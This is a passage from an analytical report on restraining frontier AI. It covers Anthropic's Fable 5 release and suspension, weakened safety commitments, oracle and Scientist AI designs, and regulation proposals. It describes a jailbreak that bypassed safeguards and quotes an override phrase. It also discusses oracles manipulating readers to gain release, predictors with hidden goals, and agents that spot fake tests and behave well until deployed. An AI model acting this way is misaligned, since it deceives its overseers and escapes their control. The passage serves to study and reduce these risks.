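The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the safeguards were real. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would disable all the protections, and didn't find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. On 2 June Anthropic had said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released a week later were strong but imprecise. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

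So better safeguards made the release possible, and Anthropic seems to have chosen the date because it wanted to move quickly. It had obvious reasons to hurry. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed to list their shares within the previous week. And if rivals were going to catch up within a year, each month of waiting would have done less to protect the public while hurting Anthropic more. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show that the share listing determined the timing.

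TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* points out that Anthropic was calling for a synchronised global slowdown in AI development when it launched the model. This is how a worried team behaves in the race model, though it also looks hypocritical. The team would prefer everyone to slow down, but it loses if it slows down alone.

Anthropic never limited the model to conversation. Its April restriction limited who could use the model, and its June safeguards limited which subjects the model would deal with. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 as able to work autonomously for longer than any previous Claude model. This should discourage supporters of a chat-only rule more than the speed of the release does, because even a developer worried enough to withhold its best model relaxed the restriction by filtering topics and left the model free to act.

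Access to the less restricted versions has also widened. In October Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme for qualifying security professionals.

### A government withdraws a model

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control law to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

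The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that this did not justify recalling a product, because every safeguard in the industry has similar narrow weaknesses and applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

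Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model tested could produce the same attack code. Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

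On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments.

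The roles of evidence, safeguards and pressure are hard to separate here. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report revealed no special danger and the government had weak grounds for acting, but Anthropic has the most to gain from that account. The new filter improved protection against one technique, which is little evidence that it would stop the next. The outcome looks more like a bargain than a finding that the model was safe, since each side had something the other wanted. Bove reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and suggests that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the company's share listing. The government gained earlier access to future models.

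The episode is evidence that a release can be stopped. Within hours, one letter removed a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The episode shows the curse in reverse, because the government alone could block the model without persuading anyone else who had tested it. A restriction that rests on one body's judgement can also end suddenly.

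### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also try to bind themselves in advance. Several have published frameworks that list the safeguards they would need for particular dangerous abilities. It is harder to decide what to do if a competitor doesn't adopt similar safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause.

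The conditions are better than nothing, but the test of overall risk has a weakness. Once one dangerous system is available, another may add little risk, so each later developer can pass the test. If ten developers each add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, each addition looks small, but together they add two points.

Under Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

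When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it also said that its models now passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might settle the matter, but they take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. This is an example of Carlsmith's point about beliefs. A company with unclear results and market pressure to move quickly will find it easy to carry on.

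Some of the protections in the old policy may also have been more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause indefinitely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected competition to make the promise harmful, although the policy admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

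The argument is coherent, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic tries to address this by separating the measures it will take regardless, such as maintaining its filters against weapons-related requests, from those it will take if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Conditional promises can help if several companies make them and can check on each other, but without a way to check, each company can wait for the others to act first.

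The framework changes fit the theory of competition better than the other cases do. Neither company cited better safeguards or evidence of lower risk as its reason for letting rivals' behaviour affect its commitments.

### The Pentagon wants fewer limits

Governments sometimes press developers to loosen restrictions, as well as to be cautious. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models in ways the company had ruled out. Bove reports that Anthropic refused to allow surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

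These limits are closer to a chatbot role than anything in the Mythos case, because they concern what an AI may do rather than who may use it. They held at least through the dispute, and Anthropic didn't give them up in the commitments it made in June to get Fable back, which dealt with testing, research and sharing information. The dispute was with a powerful customer over acceptable uses and had little to do with safeguards or new evidence. Refusing hurt the company, although Bove notes that it still relied heavily on federal contracts.

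One company's refusal has a limited effect, since a military that can't use one model can look for another. Anthropic can keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but keeping all comparable models out requires every capable supplier to refuse, or a government to decide that it doesn't want such weapons.

The same government therefore pushed for wider use of Anthropic's models in one dispute and narrower access to them in another, within about four months, citing national security both times. A government that sees AI as a source of military strength will not consistently support restraint, even if it is quick to restrict a model that it thinks might help an enemy.

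### Where restraint has lasted

Drug companies have many of the same incentives as AI companies. The first effective drug of its kind can earn billions, patients are desperate for it, and a rival may be months behind. Yet companies routinely spend years on trials before selling a new drug. Carlsmith suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability have set a minimum standard high enough to prevent a race to the bottom.

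Laws are probably the main reason drug companies test new drugs before selling them, and it took disasters to get those laws passed. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

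These rules make every competitor pass the same kind of trials, so a careful company doesn't fall behind a careless one. Patents also protect the prize while a company waits, and since 1984 American law has let companies recover some of the patent time they lose to testing and review. In the race model, this means that cutting precautions no longer gains a company much speed. An AI company that delays a release gets no such protection, and its model may be out of date within months.

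Even this system moves faster under pressure. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use in less than a year, much as we would expect from the chimpanzee example, but only after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

Human cloning is a different kind of success in holding back a technology. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody has shown that they have produced a cloned child. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have similar laws. The United States has no federal law specifically banning it, so legal bans can't be the whole explanation.

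Weak demand probably explains much of the restraint on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed embryos, a failure rate that few doctors would accept in people. Most couples who can't conceive have better options. Cloning also disgusts much of the public, so a scientist who tried it would risk a career for very little. Hardly anyone has had to give up a large, immediate benefit by not cloning people, so cloning is a poor guide to whether people will hold back an AI that can write software or find new drugs.

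One person who sees a bigger reward than others do may act alone, as happened with gene editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Most of his colleagues thought this was reckless and unnecessary, but he went ahead anyway, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

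The restraint held after he broke it. Other scientists didn't rush to follow him, because he had gained no advantage that they needed to match, and copying him would have taken a laboratory, a clinic and willing parents. A developer that released a dangerous but profitable AI system, however, would put pressure on its rivals to match it. If it also published the weights, anyone with suitable computers could use the system the same day, and punishing the developer would not remove the copies.

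## Could a powerful AI be built to answer questions and do nothing else?

Restrictions on a model last only as long as its developer keeps them, and other developers may never adopt them. Some researchers therefore hope to build an AI that answers questions extremely well but has no goals of its own, even if somebody later gives it tools. Karnofsky compares this kind of AI to Google Maps, a tool nobody expects to have goals. Building one is harder than the comparison suggests, because developers usually train an AI by rewarding good answers, and even a reward for accuracy can teach it to influence the world.

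### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an AI forecasts a company's share price three months ahead, and investors read its forecasts. If it published nothing, the price would average £100. Publishing a forecast moves the price to 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the forecast is $o$ pounds, the average price is therefore

$$F(o) = 70 + 0.6\,o$$

The obvious forecast of £100 is wrong, because publishing it raises the price to £130. A forecast of £175 is right, because publishing it raises the price to £175 ($70 + 105 = 175$). An AI rewarded for accurate public forecasts would learn to answer £175, pushing the price up by three-quarters although nobody had asked it to.

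The problem gets worse if some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Prices vary for many reasons, so even the £175 forecast would usually be slightly wrong. If the price has a standard deviation of £20 and the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty is 400. Suppose that a forecast of zero would start a panic and bankrupt the company. The shares would then be worth nothing and the penalty would be zero, so the AI would score best by making the forecast that ruins the company.

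*The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, gives an example from football. A Brazil player at the World Cup can forecast a match result accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

### Two oracles with nothing to gain from manipulation

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracles designed to avoid this kind of trouble. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer.

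Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. People ask about something a machine can measure later, such as the share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw determines whether anyone will ever see it.
3. Usually people get to see it. The system first switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then shows them the answer.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic judge waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

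If $F$ is the eventual price and $o$ is the forecast, the reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erasures count, and the average reward in those cases is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2$$

The first term is the natural variation in the price, which an unread forecast can't change. The second is zero when the forecast is £100, the average price when nobody reads the forecast. Answering £175 would add 5,625 to the penalty. Answering zero would add 10,000, because a forecast nobody has seen can't cause a panic that drives the price down. The oracle would gain no reward by persuading a reader to release it, since the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer.

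The £100 forecast would be right if nobody read it, but when people do read it, the price goes to £130. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same pattern when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, using the same 70 and 60 per cent rule. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when people did. Such an oracle would frustrate an investor, but it might suit a health ministry that asked how many people would catch a disease, because the ministry wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on a warning.

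The design works only if the oracle cannot influence the automatic judge, or affect the world except through its answer. The oracle must also be unable to predict the outcome of the draw, since it gains nothing from answering well when people will read the answer. And after an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle could foresee that people would read the second one's forecast of £100, it would answer £130.

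The automatic judge also limits what people can ask. They can get a useful answer to "Will this treatment work?" only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Asking for a new vaccine is even harder, because the judge would have to assess a design that nobody is allowed to read. A fully automatic laboratory could make and test the vaccine, but it would also give the oracle another way to affect the world.

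Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* is meant to be safe because it can convey so little:

1. People write a list of answers they consider safe, such as the names of 20 companies.
2. The oracle picks one, and people read it and act on it if they wish.
3. A week later they rank the 20 shares by performance. If the oracle's pick came in place $r$, its reward is $(20-r)/19$, which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.
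4. They settle that reward before asking anything else.

Picking one name from 20 conveys about 4.3 bits, which is too little for a persuasive speech or malicious code. The last step matters because answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the oracles might coordinate on a 10-bit message that nobody had considered.

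People always read this oracle's answers, so it can still make them come true. Suppose a large company's shares would rise 5 per cent without a recommendation, and a small company's 3 per cent. If a recommendation would add 10 points to the small company's rise but only 1 to the large company's, the oracle should pick the small one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions for which giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

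A short list lets people judge the result however they like. To choose a research project to fund, they could fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

| Request | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A share price in three months | Yes, for a world without the forecast | Only as a choice of price ranges, and the answer may move the price |
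| The best of 20 research projects | Only if somebody runs and scores the projects without seeing the answer | Yes, with a random project for comparison |
| A proof of a theorem | Yes, because a program can check it | No, because proofs are too long |
| A design for a new vaccine | Only with an automatic laboratory | Only if people already have the candidates |

Neither oracle could do the job Yudkowsky and Soares imagined for the AI that advises Alice, because that job requires long answers that people would have to read to find out whether they were any good. The oracles could still do much forecasting and selection, and a short answer can be very valuable. It can also do a lot of damage if people ask the wrong question, for example if they ask "Should we launch the missiles?" and the oracle answers "yes."

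### An oracle with no agent inside

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that an oracle may be an agent, and try to ensure that it gains nothing from manipulating people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, wants an oracle that isn't an agent. He founded LawZero in 2025 to build one, which he calls Scientist AI.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together, each a matter of degree. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and choosing actions accordingly. A chatbot role limits only affordances, while Scientist AI would limit affordances and goal-directedness and let intelligence grow.

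In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use a chess engine as an example of a goal-directed system, since it prefers winning to losing. They say a language model that has only learned to predict text has no such preference, but instructions or reinforcement learning can easily give it one. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared today's methods to training an actor, who learns first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train an AI that is more like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people behave as they do.

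LawZero would start by changing the training data. It would record most text as a fact about who claimed what, and would record only things like measurements and proven theorems as plain facts. In Bengio's example, a job applicant tells the interviewer, "I agree with you." The applicant may be lying, but certainly said it. The AI would then have to work out for itself whether each claim was true.

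The main component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for instance, it might return 0.05. A second component, the Explainer, proposes explanations for the Predictor to assess. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the Explainer suggests that the drug blocks a certain hormone. The Predictor might give this explanation a probability of 0.6, and put the chance of success at 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The answer would then be

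$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

In practice the Explainer would propose several explanations and the Predictor would average over them. The doctor could also read the explanations and object to them. Fornasiere and colleagues aren't too worried if the Explainer sometimes produces misleading arguments, because the Predictor evaluates those arguments. This lets the researchers concentrate on keeping the Predictor neutral.

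*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the Predictor's training should ignore whatever happens as a result of its answers, a property the paper calls *consequence invariance*. The Predictor learns from a fixed body of data. Its developers may add later events to the data for the next version, but they may not favour a version because its answers had good effects. This rule would be demanding for a business, because it would forbid trying two versions on customers and keeping the one they preferred.

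In the share price example, LawZero would ask the Predictor what the price would be if it published a forecast of £100, £175 or some other figure. The right answer is £130 for the first forecast and £175 for the second, and the Predictor is rewarded equally for either. These answers are more informative than the counterfactual oracle's single figure because they cover the world in which people read the forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues, who took the idea partly from Armstrong and O'Rourke, say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

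Something still has to choose between forecasts that would each come true, such as £175 and zero. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in LawZero's design, the scaffold around the Predictor makes this choice. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to follow written criteria that people can audit. This is an improvement, since a written rule is easier to inspect than a neural network, but the rule would still determine whether a company survives.

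### Could goals emerge anyway?

A network that predicts people well has to model how they plan, and it might start planning for itself. Training could produce such a network even if nobody rewarded it for planning. Bengio and colleagues respond with a theorem that limits how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

All the Predictors that random starting settings could produce can be sorted into bands by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

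They expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms that concern them would require many errors, or very large ones. The Predictor would have to report repeatedly that dangerous steps were safe, and the false reports would have to be consistent with one another. If a plan needed ten such errors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all ten would be $10^{-20}$.

A hidden goal would make the errors correlated. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern would still be rare among possible Predictors, whatever produced it, and that training doesn't directly reward it. A sceptic can answer that $C$ might be enormous. The easiest way to predict the world very accurately may be to have a planner inside the network. Training would then favour planners for their accuracy, and some of them might have aims of their own. The theorem shows what each side has to believe about $C$ and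 $R$, but not which side is right. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety case rests on assumptions, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test them.

The Explainer might help expose a hidden goal, because a goal that affected the answers could show up in the explanations. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might contain beliefs it can't express in words.

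### Turning the Predictor into an agent

People could use even a goalless Predictor to pursue their own goals. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious user could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, much like Tallinn's "master" program.

It doesn't help much that the Predictor only returns probabilities. If the software that runs the loop has a list of possible actions, it can ask how likely each one is to achieve the goal and take the best:

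$$A = \arg\max_a Q(\text{goal} \mid a)$$

This is Karnofsky's formula with the Predictor, $Q$, doing the scoring. The Explainer could supply the list. The lack of goals would protect people from the AI's own aims but not from its users'.

LawZero proposes restricting access. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the public should be able to ask only factual questions, not ones about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. The system would also estimate the harm each answer might cause. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that revealing this figure would cause serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

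LawZero thinks that the usual tricks for getting around a chatbot's safeguards would work less well on its Predictor, which would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as something somebody wrote rather than as an order. That is plausible, though LawZero says it needs more study. Resistance to these tricks would not stop someone who steals the weights from misusing the model.

### A guard for other AIs

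LawZero also plans to use the Predictor to supervise agents. Bengio compares an untrusted agent to a prisoner, who may be deceptive, and the Predictor to the guard, who must not be. A guard needs to predict an action's effects to decide whether the action is too dangerous, but doesn't need goals of its own.

Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch, an example that appears in *AI Safety* (2026). The Predictor estimates the probability of serious harm with the patch, $p_1$, and without it, $p_0$. Using the measure that Bengio and colleagues propose for checking the Predictor's own answers, the scaffold would block the patch if

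$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. If the patch would raise the risk from 1 to 3 per cent, the odds of harm roughly triple, and a threshold set at a doubling would block it. The same threshold would block an increase from one in a billion to three in a billion, yet allow an increase from 50 to 60 per cent, which only raises the odds by half. Designers would probably want an absolute limit as well.

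*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper on the mathematical limits of filtering, argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. It adds that if the Scientist AI is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent.

The objection about harmful prompts is a good reason not to rely on the guard alone, and *AI Safety* recommends combining the guard with independent checks. Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs, which partly answers the other objection. But some plans are about as hard to judge as to invent, and for those the guard would need to be roughly as capable as the agent.

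LawZero intends to build the guard first. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate aim is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that it hasn't decided what its eventual product will be. If the tool works, it would make agents safer to use, which would weaken the case for confining AI to conversation. The theorem about the Predictor doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on it, and LawZero describes these systems as a subject of current research.

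### What LawZero has built

LawZero hasn't yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. For instance, its 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but doesn't provide a finished method. The one experiment on LawZero's list of papers used existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a sentence, and found that the models could easily identify which sentence was affected. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it provides very little evidence about whether Scientist AI will work.

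Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

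A Scientist AI would probably lag behind its rivals. Its developers can't reward the Predictor for achieving things in the world, so it would miss some of the learning advantages that Gwern attributes to agents. They also have to label an enormous amount of text. Calculating exact probabilities is usually impossible, so the Predictor can only approximate them.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. That may be true within this design, where more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the right probabilities. But a Scientist AI might still be weaker than a competitor whose developers used every available training method. If it were much weaker, companies would have little commercial reason to use it as anything except a guard.

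### An AI that only writes proofs

A more extreme proposal limits an AI to mathematics. People choose a statement, the AI produces a proof or a disproof, and a simple program checks it. Hardly anyone needs to read the output, so the AI has almost no opportunity to manipulate people.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody knows what to ask such an AI to prove. They worry that some other developer will build a dangerous superintelligence, and they can't think of a theorem whose proof would prevent this. "This AI is safe" isn't a mathematical statement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if researchers could define safety precisely enough to prove it about a huge neural network, they would know so much about intelligence that they could probably design a safe AI themselves. They also suspect that the narrowness that makes a system safe limits its effect on the world.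 Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect large economic effects.

The mathematical results of 2026 have made a proof-only AI look much more valuable. OpenAI has a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to R&D World, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is betting that the company could repeat this $10 million effort for $100,000 by September 2027. At that price, major theorems would be within reach of an ordinary research grant. But Yudkowsky and Soares's objection stands, because a theorem about fluids doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

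The results also don't show that developers can build a narrow system with this ability. The Anthropic models that converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also designed electronic devices, and Anthropic sells the models as agents. A company could connect such a model only to a proof checker, but the model would keep its other abilities, and anyone who removed the restriction could use them.

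Proofs about software are a more promising use. People can precisely define a property such as "this program never reveals its password file." In 2009 Australian researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years, although seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, many more programs could have them, and both human hackers and rogue AIs would find fewer flaws to exploit. The proofs wouldn't protect against a mistake in the specification or an employee who gives away a password.

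Some people have told Yudkowsky and Soares that governments could ban every AI that does anything except write proofs. They agree that this might work, but say that all the protection would come from the worldwide enforcement. That slightly understates the value of the proofs, which could help secure inspectors' computers against the AIs they were looking for.

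## What rules could keep powerful AI in limited roles?

An extreme rule would ban all AI worldwide except systems that only write proofs. Most proposals would leave far more AI in use. Some limit the computing power that goes into a model, others limit how freely it may act, and one would forbid developers to build a certain kind of planner.

### Limits on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has only the first. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has expert-level intelligence at one task. Aguirre's rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties:

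| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
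| Above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. The caps are $10^{27}$ operations in total and $10^{20}$ operations per second while the model runs. A computer running at the per-second cap would reach the total cap in $10^7$ seconds, or about four months. Companies would have to report any model above $10^{25}$ operations in total or $10^{18}$ per second. If a small model learns from a large one's output, its total includes the computation that went into the large one, so companies couldn't use this method to avoid the cap.

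Aguirre would enforce the caps through hardware, because software is easy to copy but the chips are scarce. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could contain a secret key and stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. It could also connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster. Response times could show roughly where a chip is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a signed message within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

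The United States would begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the cap. It would then require registration and negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries to create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

Aguirre concedes that the caps would become less useful as methods improve. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes $10^{27}$ operations today would take about $10^{25}$ in five years. The cap may already be too loose. Anthropic says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Aguirre's broader counting method would give higher totals, but a cap of $10^{27}$ would probably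 have stopped few of these models.

He also wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which means their developers would pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer would escape strict liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

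The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Insurance would make companies pay for part of the risk in advance, but no insurer could cover the loss of civilisation. Aguirre says liability is ultimately the wrong tool for risks on that scale, but he proposes it because legislators could introduce it faster than a licensing system. He also wants courts to be able to halt dangerous work.

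Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would have very little ability to act "even under modest modification". A model trained for long tasks wouldn't qualify just because a company offers it in a chat window, since adding a 60-line loop is a modest modification. The test is sensible because it considers what the model could easily become, but it also makes the exemption much harder to get than the name "passive" suggests.

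### Limits on autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit on how much control people give up, whatever computing power a system uses. Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into a year later. They distinguish five levels:

1. A *simple processor* produces output that has no effect on what the program does next.
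2. A *router* chooses between paths that people have written.
3. A *tool call* lets the model choose a function and what to put into it.
4. A *multi-step agent* decides what to do next and when to stop, using functions that people have supplied.
5. A *fully autonomous agent* writes new code and runs it.

They considered how greater autonomy might affect each of 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. But small errors compound, individually harmless actions can do damage in combination, and an outsider who hijacks an agent gets everything it has access to. At the first four levels, developers control which functions exist and can block some of them, such as communication with strangers. At the fifth level, the agent can write functions that nobody foresaw.

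Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming, and people found the mistake by checking other warning systems. This example is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to keep them in charge of an agent that fixes software bugs.

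The boundary is also hard to apply now that ordinary coding agents routinely write and run programs. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a secure sandbox might be acceptable. The rule would then depend on how secure the sandbox is, and the test incidents of summer 2026 showed how badly sandboxes can fail.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, suggests limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow sequences of $T$, gather more experience, and then consider $T+1$. A chat-only rule is roughly the lowest such limit, with a person involved after every reply.

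This would let regulators relax the rule gradually, but they would have to measure the risk again at each length rather than assume that a slightly longer sequence is about as safe as the last. If each extra action made a sequence 1 per cent riskier, a sequence with 1,000 extra actions would be about 21,000 times as risky. It is also unclear what counts as one action, because a single terminal command can start a program that does a million things. If a click on "approve" restarted the count, users who approve almost every request would keep restarting it.

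### A ban on long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose acting earlier, by prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which are systems designed to prefer whichever plan will best serve a goal over a long period. The main example is an AI trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long time. If people might one day withhold that reward, the AI has an incentive to take away their ability to do so.

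The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. To find out whether an agent would escape control, testers have to give it what looks like an opportunity. The agent may escape if the opportunity is real, but if it recognises a fake one, it can behave well until release. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that tricking agents could work for years and produce good results for hundreds of papers, then fail with the first agent that saw through the trick.

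The ban would apply to building such agents as well as releasing them, so it would cover a model that never left its developer. A company also couldn't train a long-range planner and then release it as a chatbot. The ban's limit is close to the distinction Barak and Edelman make between short-term and long-term goals. It would permit, for instance, a design by Cohen in which an AI talks to one person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it gets during that conversation. Opening the door ends the conversation, so the AI has no incentive to influence anything outside.

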